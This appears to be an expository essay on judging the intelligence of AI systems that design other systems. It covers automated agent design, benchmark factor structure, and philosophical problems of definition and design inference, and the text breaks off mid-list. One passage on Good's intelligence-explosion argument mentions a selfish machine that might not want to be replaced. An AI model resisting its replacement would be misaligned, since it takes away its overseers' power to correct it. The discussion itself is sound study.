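# Recognising Intelligence in Systems That Design Other Systems

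## The question and the terms it needs

Some computer systems produce other computer systems. A program can write programs, a search procedure can find better software for running an AI model, and one AI model can train another. People who want to know whether such a system is intelligent usually have to judge it by what it has made. Philosophers discussed versions of this problem long before computers existed. It is now a practical problem too, because AI developers use AI systems to build AI systems.

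In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to write programs that solve puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of patterned grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a solver cannot get far on rules that its maker wrote in beforehand. In each round, GPT-4 described an idea for a solver, wrote it as code and revised the draft twice to make sure that it was new. The experimenters' software then ran the solver on 20 puzzles and added it, with its score, to an archive that GPT-4 received as input for the next round. Over 25 rounds, the procedure found solvers that outperformed five designs by human researchers on 60 other puzzles.

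Suppose that an evaluator receives one of these solvers without its history, runs it on some puzzles and watches it succeed. The evaluator then learns that another program wrote it. There are four claims the evaluator might now want to make:

1. The product works.
2. The product is intelligent.
3. The designer is intelligent.
4. The designer is generally intelligent: it can do well across many kinds of task, including new ones.

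### Why each claim needs its own evidence

A product can work without being intelligent. A table of stored answers would pass any test whose questions its author knew in advance, but nobody would call it intelligent. A working product also does not need an intelligent designer. Compilers, which translate human-readable code into processor instructions, produce working programs by following fixed rules. A compiled payroll program calculates wages correctly, and any cleverness in it came from the person who wrote the source code.

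An intelligent product is better evidence of an intelligent designer, but it is not conclusive either. Natural selection produced human minds, and Chalmers points out in *The Singularity* (2010) that evolution needs no prior intelligence or forethought. Many artificial designers also generate candidates, score them and keep the good ones, so the comparison matters even if natural selection is not a designer. Chalmers reserves the word "creation" for something more direct. Hu and colleagues saw signs that the designer in their experiment did more than generate and select. The best ARC solver combined ideas that had appeared separately in rounds 5, 11 and 12, which suggests that the designer built on its own discoveries. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025), a follow-up on mathematics, reading and science questions, weakens that interpretation. A designer that ignored its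 earlier designs did better than one that received the whole accumulated archive, and a designer shown only its best earlier designs did better still. So some of the success came from repeated sampling, and some from the choice of what to show the designer.

It is just as easy to assume too quickly that an intelligent designer is generally intelligent. Neural architecture search is a family of procedures for finding good layouts for neural networks, and according to Hu and colleagues it had produced the best image-recognition networks of a widely used type. Someone could call such a procedure intelligent at its job without expecting it to plan a bridge. A more recent case is harder to judge. In late 2025 the company Poetiq built a puzzle solver on top of Google's Gemini 3 Pro model. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC tests, verified that it scored 54 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2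 at about $30 a task. An observer objected that the approach might not carry over to other work. According to The Decoder, Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the "meta system" behind it was meant for general use. That may be true, but the 54 percent score is evidence about the solver, and only products for quite different tasks could support the claim about the meta system.

Hu and colleagues gathered some evidence of that kind. They ran the same procedure on ARC and four other tests, which covered reading comprehension, mathematics, science and a mixture of subjects, and changed only the task description. The designer produced strong solvers for each. It therefore showed some breadth that neural architecture search lacks, but all five tests consist of short questions with checkable answers, and the designer made only one kind of thing.

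The inference also fails in the other direction. A gifted programmer can write a dull program because someone asked for one, so an unintelligent product is no evidence that its designer lacks intelligence.

### The basic terms

The *designer* is the system under evaluation, and its outputs are working systems. A *product* is a system the designer has made. The *evaluator* is the person, fixed test or another AI system that judges the designer.

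Under these definitions, the evaluator must decide what counts as part of the designer. In the ARC experiment, the evaluator could count GPT-4 alone, or GPT-4 plus the loop that ran it, the archive and the scoring. Hu and colleagues also supplied a framework of fewer than 100 lines of code, with ready-made functions for calling a language model, and put the five human designs into the archive at the start. A verdict on "the designer" means little unless the evaluator says which of these parts it covers.

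A *harness* is the software around an AI model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing from the developer of the Claude models, points out that anyone who evaluates an "agent" is evaluating a model and a harness together. The choice of harness can change the score a lot. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to the ARC puzzles, with a harness that treats all developers' models alike, and 99.9 percent with one that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests. An AI system can also design a harness. Each ARC solver of 2024 was code, written by a stronger model, that arranged calls to GPT-3.5. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent writes harnesses that outscore a hand-built one on a test of technical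 computer work.

A *held-out task* is a task that the evaluator keeps from the designer and its products until testing. Some tasks are held out more strictly than others. The 2024 search never used the 60 test puzzles, but they came from ARC's public training set, so GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could have been trained on them. Poetiq's solver faced a stricter check. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that its 54 percent score came from ARC Prize's Semi-Private Test Set, whose puzzles are not public.

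A *floor* is a level of ability that a system has been shown to reach, and a *ceiling* is a level that it has been shown not to exceed. Success on a properly held-out task establishes a floor, but failure does not establish a ceiling, because a system can fail many times at a task it sometimes solves. A system that solves a task in one attempt out of a hundred has about a 37 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of failing a hundred independent attempts in a row. An evaluator who saw only those failures could easily conclude that the task was beyond the system. The task itself may also be broken, which Anthropic advises is the most likely explanation when a leading model fails every one of many attempts. In Terminal-Bench, a test of technical computer work, for example, some tasks required a script but did not specify where to save it, while the grading software checked one particular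 place.

To establish a ceiling, an evaluator needs an argument that covers every attempt the system could make. Such arguments are sometimes easy to accept. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, gives the example that chimpanzees will never create an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, no matter how long they work on it. No argument that simple is available for artificial designers, because people can alter them, speed them up and fit them with new harnesses.

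### Good's argument about machines that design machines

An evaluator can learn a good deal about a chess program's chess from its moves, but very little about anything else. A designer that writes code can produce a far wider range of things. Hu and colleagues note that ordinary programming languages can in principle express any agent, so such a designer could produce solvers for any problem that a program can solve, as well as other designers.

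I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, saw what might follow from this. In an essay of 1962, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he imagined educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned the idea into an argument, which has three steps:

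1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human being at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Chalmers fills in the last step. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and that machine can design something more intelligent than anything people can design, then it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

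The argument assumes that intelligence is a single property that can be compared between systems. Without this, "more intelligent than itself" has no meaning. It also assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers regards this as the most promising assumption to challenge. Returns might diminish, so that a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even after endless generations, intelligence would then be only about 21 percent above the starting point. Or more intelligent systems might not be better at designing intelligent systems at all.

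A machine able to design a better one might not do so, and the process might not continue indefinitely. Good remarked in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. Hall separates the ability to make an equal from the ability to improve without limit. If people could build an AI as intelligent as a person, that AI could presumably build another, but it would not follow that it could build a better one. Early programs that learned to extend their own abilities did well for a while and then stalled, which led some researchers to call the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall is nevertheless hopeful, arguing that science as a community shows no upper bound on what it can learn. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) offers a formal reason to think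 that a chain of machines designing ever more intelligent machines must end.

The direction of Good's argument matters more to an evaluator than its conclusion. Good argues from intelligence to design ability. A machine better than people at every intellectual activity will be better at design, because design is one of those activities. The evaluator has seen good designs and wants to infer intelligence from them. Good's premises do not support that inference, just as knowing that a great all-round athlete runs fast does not show that a fast runner is a great all-round athlete.

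Chalmers also shows that much of the argument works without the word "intelligence". It needs only some capacity, such as programming ability, that grows along with the ability to create systems that have more of it. If reasoning ability rises with programming ability, then both could increase together, whether or not either counts as intelligence. An evaluator could likewise measure specific capacities one at a time, but would then need separate evidence for each link between them, because Chalmers warns that abilities which go together in people may not go together in machines.

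### Two difficulties

Researchers disagree about what intelligence is. Psychologists have known for a century that people who do well on one sort of mental test tend to do well on others. Many explain this by a single underlying factor, but others reject that explanation. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities and some of these work against each other. The same article describes a Google DeepMind scheme that grades AI systems by level of performance but doesn't specify which tasks to use or how many of them would make a system general. In September 2026, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and the president of OpenAI suggested that artificial general intelligence had arrived,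 but AGI Society notes that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

Philosophers have made the same complaint about the argument for an intelligence explosion. After a talk in which Chalmers presented a version of it, the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) objected that he had refused to define even "AI", and that philosophical analysis cannot begin without clear terms. His published paper defines human-level AI, for instance, as AI at least as intelligent as an average person, and the next grade up as AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person. But these definitions rank systems by intelligence without explaining what intelligence is, and *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) calls for a more careful treatment of that question. Turing had responded to the problem of definition in 1950 by replacing the question of whether machines think with a test.

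The other difficulty is that the designer may exceed its evaluator. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" A minor version of this problem has already occurred in a routine customer-service test described by Anthropic, in which its model Opus 4.5 had to deal with a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the people who wrote the test had foreseen, and the test marked it as a failure. A person who read the record could see what had happened, but if no person fully understands what a designer produces, an evaluator might be unable to tell a better solution from a mistake.

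An evaluator who faces both difficulties first has to decide what would count as recognising intelligence without a definition. The evaluator then examines what the products reveal about their designer and finds a way to score the designer by the skills it can produce. The score does not show how well the designer understands what it builds, or how to divide the credit among the designer, its search procedure, its tools and the people who set it up. The evaluator also has to choose a judge, which may be another AI system, and work out what any judge can establish about a designer more capable than itself.

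## Recognising something before it is defined

Plato's dialogue *Meno* contains an argument that nobody can find a definition they do not already have. Socrates and Meno, a young aristocrat, are trying to say what virtue is. Meno offers several definitions, Socrates finds fault with each, and Meno loses patience. As Ebrey translates the passage in *Meno's Paradox in Context* (2014), Meno asks how Socrates can search for something when he does not know at all what it is. And if Socrates happens to hit upon it, "how will you know that this is the thing you didn't know?" Socrates restates the complaint as a dilemma. With intelligence in place of virtue, it runs:

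1. An evaluator either knows what intelligence is or does not.
2. An evaluator who knows has no need to search.
3. An evaluator who does not know could not recognise the right answer on meeting it.
4. So the search is either pointless or hopeless.

The argument uses "know" in two senses. Knowing what a thing is can mean being able to pick out examples of it or being able to state its definition. If it means picking out examples, step 2 is false, because a person who can recognise clever people may still want to learn what they have in common. If it means stating a definition, step 3 is doubtful, because an evaluator with no definition of intelligence can still be sure that a compiler is not intelligent and reject any definition that includes compilers.

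The philosopher Peter Geach brought a similar charge against Socrates himself in 1966. According to Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, Geach accused Socrates of assuming that people cannot know they are applying a word correctly unless they can give a general criterion for it, and that examples therefore cannot help them find the criterion. Geach thought this plainly wrong, but he added that people who disagree about both the examples and the criterion have nothing to discuss. Burnyeat, in *Examples in epistemology*, relaxes this condition. People can question both at once, as long as whoever proposes a definition accepts some examples to test it against. Those examples are beliefs that may be overturned during the discussion.

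Separating the two senses of "know" removes only part of the difficulty. Ebrey argues that Socrates wants a definition that explains why all the examples are examples, and that such a definition is hard to recognise. People who have lost their keys can recognise them because they know what keys are, but someone sent to find "my nephew's favourite thing to play with" could pick it up without realising. Similarly, if a man called Jeff is both virtuous and knowledgeable, that does not show that virtue is knowledge, because the two qualities may simply coincide in him. Intelligence raises the same problem on a larger scale. The agreed examples are nearly all people, who use language, make plans and learn new tasks. Definitions based on any of these abilities will fit people equally well, but will give different results for a machine that has only one of them.

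### The problem of the criterion

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a related circle. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, compares sorting beliefs with sorting apples. People can separate good apples from bad because they already know how each kind looks and tastes. To separate good beliefs from bad they need a method, but they can check the method only by seeing whether it picks out the good beliefs. For intelligence, the argument becomes:

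1. To tell which systems are intelligent, an evaluator needs a correct criterion of intelligence.
2. To tell whether a criterion is correct, an evaluator needs to know which systems are intelligent.
3. So the evaluator can do neither.

Chisholm describes two ways to resist the conclusion. A "methodist" starts from a criterion and uses it to judge cases, while a "particularist" starts from clear cases and derives a criterion from them. He prefers particularism because a broad criterion adopted before looking at any cases is arbitrary and may reject genuine cases along with false ones. He quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who said that a traveller whose road ends in a coal pit needs no great judgment to know that he has gone wrong. Likewise, if a criterion of intelligence counts a table of stored answers as intelligent, the evaluator has good reason to think the criterion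 is wrong.

Particularists deny step 1, at least for clear cases, but Chisholm admits that they assume what the sceptic questions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* describes an alternative, reflective equilibrium, in which people start with beliefs of both kinds and revise either until they fit together.

None of these replies resolves a weaker form of the puzzle. Wolfsdorf discusses a reading of Plato on which someone without a definition can know some examples but cannot judge in general. He rejects it as an account of what Socrates believed, but it is plausible as a claim about evaluators. An evaluator can be confident in judging engineers and compilers and still have no idea how to judge GPT-4 in a search loop.

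### Replacing the question

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, declined to define "machine" and "think" from ordinary usage because, he said, that would turn the question of whether machines can think into an opinion poll. He asked instead whether a machine could do well in an imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. People can settle this question by playing the game, without agreeing on what thinking is.

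The new question still depends on an agreed example. It is of interest only because nearly everyone accepts that the person in the game can think, and because conversation seems closely connected with thinking. Turing himself raised the strong objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He replied that the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. That is reasonable, but it means that a machine's failure proves very little, although success counts in its favour. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, adds that the test works best for machines at or below the human level. If a system designs programs unlike any that people write, an evaluator would learn little from its failure to pass as human.

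### Defining intelligence by the tests

In 1923, the psychologist Boring proposed in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that measurable intelligence should mean whatever the tests test, until further observation allowed a broader definition. He based this on the observations that people differ widely in their scores on an intelligence test, that they cannot change their scores much by trying again, and that a different test gives roughly the same differences between them. The general view that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it later became known as operationalism.

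The journalist Walter Lippmann had attacked the comparison with ordinary measurement a year earlier. Lippmann (1922) wrote in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that a foot rule measures length because people had learned to isolate length, whether in soldiers or in bricks. Nobody had isolated intelligence in that way. A strict operationalist can answer that there is nothing to isolate because the test defines intelligence. But then the test cannot be wrong, and a table of stored answers is intelligent whenever it contains the right answers. Each new test also defines a new kind of intelligence, so the rough agreement between tests that Boring started from becomes a coincidence. Boring's own version avoids most of these problems because he offered the definition as a starting point.

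### Correcting the measure and the examples together

The history of the thermometer, as told in Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004), shows how people can start from a poor standard, in this case touch, and improve it. People first trusted simple instruments that showed only "warmer" or "cooler" because the instruments mostly agreed with touch. Later they trusted the instruments over touch when the two disagreed. For example, if someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while an instrument gives one reading. People accepted the instrument's reading, partly because it made sense of the conflict between the hands.

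Adding numbers to thermometers brought back Chisholm's circle. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can all be set to read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, but when the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, an experimenter would need a thermometer already known to be right. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed more closely. Chang calls this repeated correction "epistemic iteration". The HPS Podcast describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of the inquiry to correct that position.

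An evaluator of designers could follow the same procedure:

1. Fix some examples. Experienced software engineers are intelligent designers. Compilers and random generators of code are not.
2. Build a provisional measure that puts these examples in the right order, such as how well a designer's products do on several unlike kinds of held-out task.
3. Compare it with measures that work in a different way, such as how many drafts the designer needs, or how well it copes when someone takes away a familiar component.
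4. Revise. If the measures agree with each other and conflict with one of the examples, reconsider the example. If they conflict with each other, repair them or accept that they measure different things.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains what the comparison in step 3 has to establish. A construct is an attribute, such as intelligence or anxiety, that no single observation defines, but a theory can link it to other attributes and to things psychologists can observe. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores behave as the theory predicts. For example, a theory of intelligence might predict that children's scores rise with age and adults' scores stay fairly steady, which is what Boring reported.

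When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and the failure alone does not show which. Researchers can protect a favourite test for a long time by blaming the theory or the experiment. The best defence against this is to write down predictions before collecting the scores. An evaluator who thinks the measure in step 2 captures intelligence should be willing to predict, for instance, that high-scoring designers will perform almost as well when someone rewords their instructions.

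### Whether AI models' scores share one factor

The procedure worked for heat because temperature is a single quantity. Thermometers filled with the three liquids give different readings, but except for water near its freezing point, they rank objects in the same order from coldest to hottest. A conversion table can therefore turn an alcohol reading into a mercury reading. If different tests rank AI models in different orders, no table can convert scores on one test into scores on another.

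The research organisation Epoch AI has compared how different benchmarks, or standard tests, rank the same models. The median rank correlation is 0.73, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, because of this agreement. But the correlations are high partly because the comparison mixes old and new models, and almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025.

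Researchers have also asked how much of the variation in scores a single factor accounts for. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. Factor analysis treats the correlations between tests as effects of a few unobserved variables. In tests of people, one component typically captures 40 to 60 percent of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

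The results for AI models conflict. Burnell and colleagues' *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found one strong general factor, as did Krakauer and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI's analysis of the data behind its index, found a weaker general factor.

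| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models | Factor analysis | Three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | Factor analysis | General factor with 66 percent of the variation, plus a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One factor with 75 percent |
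| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards, models with at least eight scores | Principal components | About half on one component, with a borderline second |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Principal components | 90 percent on one component, or 77 percent without the trend over time |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Four of the tests that Burnell and colleagues used form the separate language-modelling factor. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science, and none of them tests language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* argues more broadly that a set of tests can reveal the structure of intelligence only if it covers most of the relevant abilities, and that psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set for people.

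In Krakauer's study, the figure dropped from 90 to 77 percent after he estimated how much each score rises with a model's release date and removed that trend. A model that was good for its date on one test still tended to be good for its date on the others, so general progress over time does not explain all of the agreement between tests.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among models from the next six months, and 64 percent among those released later. The last figure rests on only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Scores near the top of a test also leave little variation to analyse. As further evidence, he subtracts the general factor from the scores and finds that the remainders are mostly negatively correlated,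 with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as hidden specialisation, but the subtraction would produce much the same figure by itself. When five tests have almost equal weight in the general factor, each model's remainders must add up to about zero, so even random remainders of equal size would have an average correlation of −0.25.

Epoch AI's second component is easier to interpret. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The component is only borderline significant, but it matches what Anthropic was known to be working on. It also shows how AI models differ from thermometers, since a Claude model could be ahead of a rival on one kind of test and behind it on another.

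A strong general factor might have either of two causes, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the contingent case, developers work separately on many abilities because customers want them all, so the scores rise together. The benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic's effort on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

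Benchmarks give less independent evidence than thermometers that work on different physical principles, because developers train their models on overlapping text and with the same well-known tests in mind. Ilić and Gignac conclude that the scores support a claim of general achievement, like that of a student who has covered the syllabus, but not of general intelligence. Even the intervals on the scale are partly conventional. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 85 to 100.

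Intelligence in current AI models is therefore enough like temperature to allow a rough ranking of models that are far apart, but not of models that are close. The resemblance does not show that the models share a single underlying ability.

### A designer unlike any agreed example

All five studies looked at language models, and none studied designers. A comparable study of designers would need many of them, each producing systems for many different tasks. Its findings would still cover only the kinds of designer in the sample. A designer that evolved its programs by random variation and had never been trained on human text might have a quite different mix of strengths.

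People who wanted to measure heat beyond the range of mercury thermometers faced a similar problem. The potter Josiah Wedgwood estimated the temperature of his kilns from how much small pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics thought his figures were far too high. They had other methods, such as air thermometers and timing how long a hot object took to cool, but each relied on an unproven assumption. In Chang's account, the main strength of these rival methods was that they agreed with each other.

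An evaluator can extend a measure of intelligence in the same way, by taking at least two measures that work for different reasons and give sensible results for familiar designers, then applying both to the unfamiliar one. Epoch AI suggests a similar check for language models, which is to find a test of something unusual that the models could not have seen in training and see whether its scores follow the general factor. However, outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure what is unusual for them.

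If the measures agree on the unfamiliar designer, the evaluator has grounds for a verdict that a further measure could still overturn. If they disagree, the evaluator should report each result separately. Neural architecture search, for example, would do very well at designing image-recognition networks but could not attempt to design a payroll program. Averaging those two results would hide this difference, which is the most useful thing the evaluator had learned.

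## Inferring an intelligent maker from the thing it made

Sometimes an evaluator cannot test the designer because only the product is available. It might be a program with no record of who or what wrote it. In his 2008 essay *Recognizing Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considered an extreme version of this case. A traveller lands on an alien planet and finds a gleaming metal machine. Its flexible superconducting cables carry large currents, and dozens of gears turn in perfect mesh. The traveller has no idea what the machine is for, yet feels sure that something intelligent built it.

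This was awkward for Yudkowsky, who regards intelligence as a kind of optimisation. Optimisation means picking, from many possible outcomes, one of the few that score well on some goal. An observer who does not know the goal seems unable to tell whether an outcome scores well.

His answer is that the traveller recognises solutions to smaller problems that many goals have in common:

- Hard metal keeps its shape. If a maker wants the same thing tomorrow as today, a machine that lasts will still be useful tomorrow.
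- Gears carry force from one place to another, which helps any maker who finds it cheaper to generate force centrally and distribute it. Most random shapes turning against each other would fail to mesh or fly apart.
- Superconducting cable carries current, whatever the current is for.

These solutions do not help with every goal. A maker whose wishes changed at random from moment to moment would gain nothing from durable metal, and its products would look like noise. Yudkowsky concludes that the traveller is still assuming that the aliens' goals are orderly. The same assumption lets someone who sees aliens making cheesecakes in many places and at many times conclude that they like cheesecake. Without it, the traveller would have no more reason to call the machine designed than to call a rainstorm designed.

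Taking durability as the sign of good design can mislead an observer in some cases. A bomb, for example, works by flying apart, though even a bomb has to stay in one piece until someone uses it.

An evaluator can read a program in the same way. Code that checks stored data for errors is useful for almost any purpose, so it suggests that something optimised the program. But a designer such as GPT-4 learned from large amounts of human code, so the error check may show only that a human programmer solved that problem years ago.

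### Counting optimisation in bits

Shortly before the essay on the alien machine, Yudkowsky had proposed a way to measure optimisation in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The evaluator needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst and a way to count them. The measure is then:

bits of optimisation = log₂ (all options ÷ options at least as good as the one achieved)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, gives an example with eight possible outcomes. Two of them, including the second-best itself, are at least as good as the second-best, so reaching it shows log₂ (8 ÷ 2) = 2 bits of optimisation. Each further bit halves the chance that a random pick would do as well.

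Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) possible programs of a certain length, and 2¹⁰ (1,024) of them do a job at least as well as the product. The product then shows 40 − 10 = 30 bits, and a random pick would do as well about once in a billion tries.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure leaves out the number of attempts. If the designer tried 4,096 (2¹²) programs at random and kept the best, that program would typically rank near the top 1 in 4,096, which is worth about 12 bits. The other 18 bits could have come from knowledge of the job, from inherited structure such as a library of working parts, or from luck. Only about one such search in 262,000 would find a program this good by luck.

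The figure of 12 bits applies to independent guesses. A search that keeps partial successes can do much better. If a program consisted of 30 yes-or-no choices, and each right choice raised the score by itself, the designer could change one choice at a time and find the best program in about 30 tests, whereas random guessing would need about a billion. So the other 18 bits might reflect a job that is easy to solve piece by piece, rather than any prior knowledge in the designer.

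The result also depends on which options the evaluator counts and which goal the evaluator has in mind. The product is the same in every row of this table:

| What the evaluator counts | All options | At least as good | Bits shown | Bits left after 2¹² random attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All programs of that length | 2⁴⁰ | 2¹⁰ | 30 | 18 |
| Only programs that run without crashing | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁰ | 15 | 3 |
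| All programs, with speed added to the goal | 2⁴⁰ | 2⁴ | 36 | 24 |

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the simple count with a default probability, which is the chance of an outcome at least this good if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. One reader replied that choosing the default is the whole problem. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, so getting one in the desert shows more optimisation. For a language model, random strings of characters would be a poor default, because nearly everything it writes as code already looks like a program.

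Choosing the goal is risky because an evaluator can invent one to suit the product. Anyone can look at 30 coin flips and claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that mentioning a goal shorten the total description of what happened. For an arbitrary sequence of flips, stating the goal takes as many words as listing the flips. If the coin always lands heads, the description is already short without adding that the coin wants to land heads. Mentioning a goal is useful when an observer cannot predict a system's steps in detail but can predict where it will end up, even if someone interferes with it.

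A high score also isn't necessarily evidence for a designer, as another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out. If any real designer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit product counts against a designer, even though a random pick would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The evaluator has to ask how probable the product would be both with a designer and without one.

### Natural selection as a maker

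Even if the evaluator can rule out chance, natural selection remains a possible explanation, and it has produced both gears and wires. *Interacting Gears Synchronize Propulsive Leg Movements in a Jumping Insect* (Burrows and Sutton, 2013) describes young planthoppers with a curved strip of 10 to 12 gear teeth on each hind leg. The strips mesh and make both legs push off within microseconds of each other, which stops the insect from spinning as it jumps. Nerve signals, which last about a millisecond, could hardly be that precise. When the researchers worked the tendon of one leg's jumping muscle, the other leg moved too, even in a dead insect. Adults lose the gears, possibly because they no longer moult and could not replace a broken tooth. Sutton told The Independent that the gears "are not designed; they are evolved". *Completely engaged three-dimensional mandibular gear-like structures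 in the adult horned beetles* (2019) reports that horned beetles have larger gears in their jaws, and that these stay engaged whether the jaws open or close.

The wires belong to cable bacteria, which form chains of more than 10,000 cells and conduct electricity over centimetres. In *Efficient long-range conduction in cable bacteria through nickel protein wires*, Boschker, Cook and colleagues (2021) found that each wire has a conductive protein core and an insulating protein shell. The estimated current density in each wire is comparable to that in household copper wiring. The junctions between cells also connect the wires to each other, so the network has backup routes. These wires solve much the same problem as the alien cables, although they are not superconductors.

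From the gears and wires, the traveller can therefore recognise an optimisation process, but still has to show that it was intelligent. Yudkowsky counts natural selection as an optimisation process, but he reserves "intelligence" for efficient optimisation across many domains. He rates natural selection's intelligence at about zero because it has to run millions of real experiments.

In *[SEQ RERUN] Recognizing Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, one reader complained that Yudkowsky only suggests this further step is possible. The reader imagined alien "bees" that assemble metal machines by instinct, as real bees build hives. Another participant proposed asking whether the machine reproduces, and whether making its materials requires far more heat than the surroundings provide, since living things can use metal but do not smelt it. Those questions would help with the alien machine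 but not with software.

### The watchmaker objection

Some of Yudkowsky's first readers thought he was close to repeating a well-known argument for the existence of God. The English clergyman William Paley argued that someone who finds a watch on a heath should infer a watchmaker, and that living things must also have a maker because they show even more signs of design. Fitelson, Stephens and Sober, in *How Not to Detect Design*, accept the inference from the watch. The difficulty is explaining why the same reasoning should fail for an eye.

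Yudkowsky replied that Paley correctly observed that living things are highly optimised, but wrongly concluded that God was responsible. An alien intelligence is a very different hypothesis from God, because the universe has already produced intelligence at least once. This fairly answers the religious part of the charge. But the universe has also produced natural selection, so the reply does not help the traveller choose between an alien engineer and an alien evolutionary process.

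Someone who finds a watch can rule out selection as the explanation for its design, because watches do not reproduce and so could not have improved over generations without help. Many artificial designers, however, keep an archive of earlier programs, copy them with changes and score the results, which is everything selection needs. An evaluator who finds one of these programs therefore cannot rule out selection.

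### Complexity is a poor sign of a maker

Paley's argument encourages people to look for complexity. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, points out that most natural objects look more complicated than most artefacts, with exceptions such as crystals and bubbles. Very simple rules can produce great complexity, so a complicated object does not need an intelligent source. He suggests that people make simpler things because they usually need to foresee what those things will do, a constraint that does not apply to nature.

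The grains in a pile of mud are arranged in a very complicated way, but nobody looks for the pile's maker. A salt crystal shaped like a perfect dodecahedron would be much easier to describe, yet it would suggest a maker much more strongly, because salt naturally forms cubes.

If Wolfram is right, a tidy program is evidence that its designer could foresee what it would do, but only weak evidence, because a blind search that penalises long programs will also produce short ones. A tangled program is also weak evidence against foresight, since its designer might be able to follow code that the evaluator cannot.

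### Methods for detecting design

Montañez (2016), in *Detecting Intelligence*, argues that the Turing test has the same logic as intelligent design, the theory that features of living things or the universe reveal a designer. In Turing's test, the judge sees only the words of a hidden sender. By a theorem of information theory, the judge's verdict cannot contain more information about the sender than those words do. The test can therefore work only if intelligent and unintelligent senders produce detectably different things. Montañez draws three conclusions:

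1. If words can carry reliable signs of intelligence, natural objects might carry them too.
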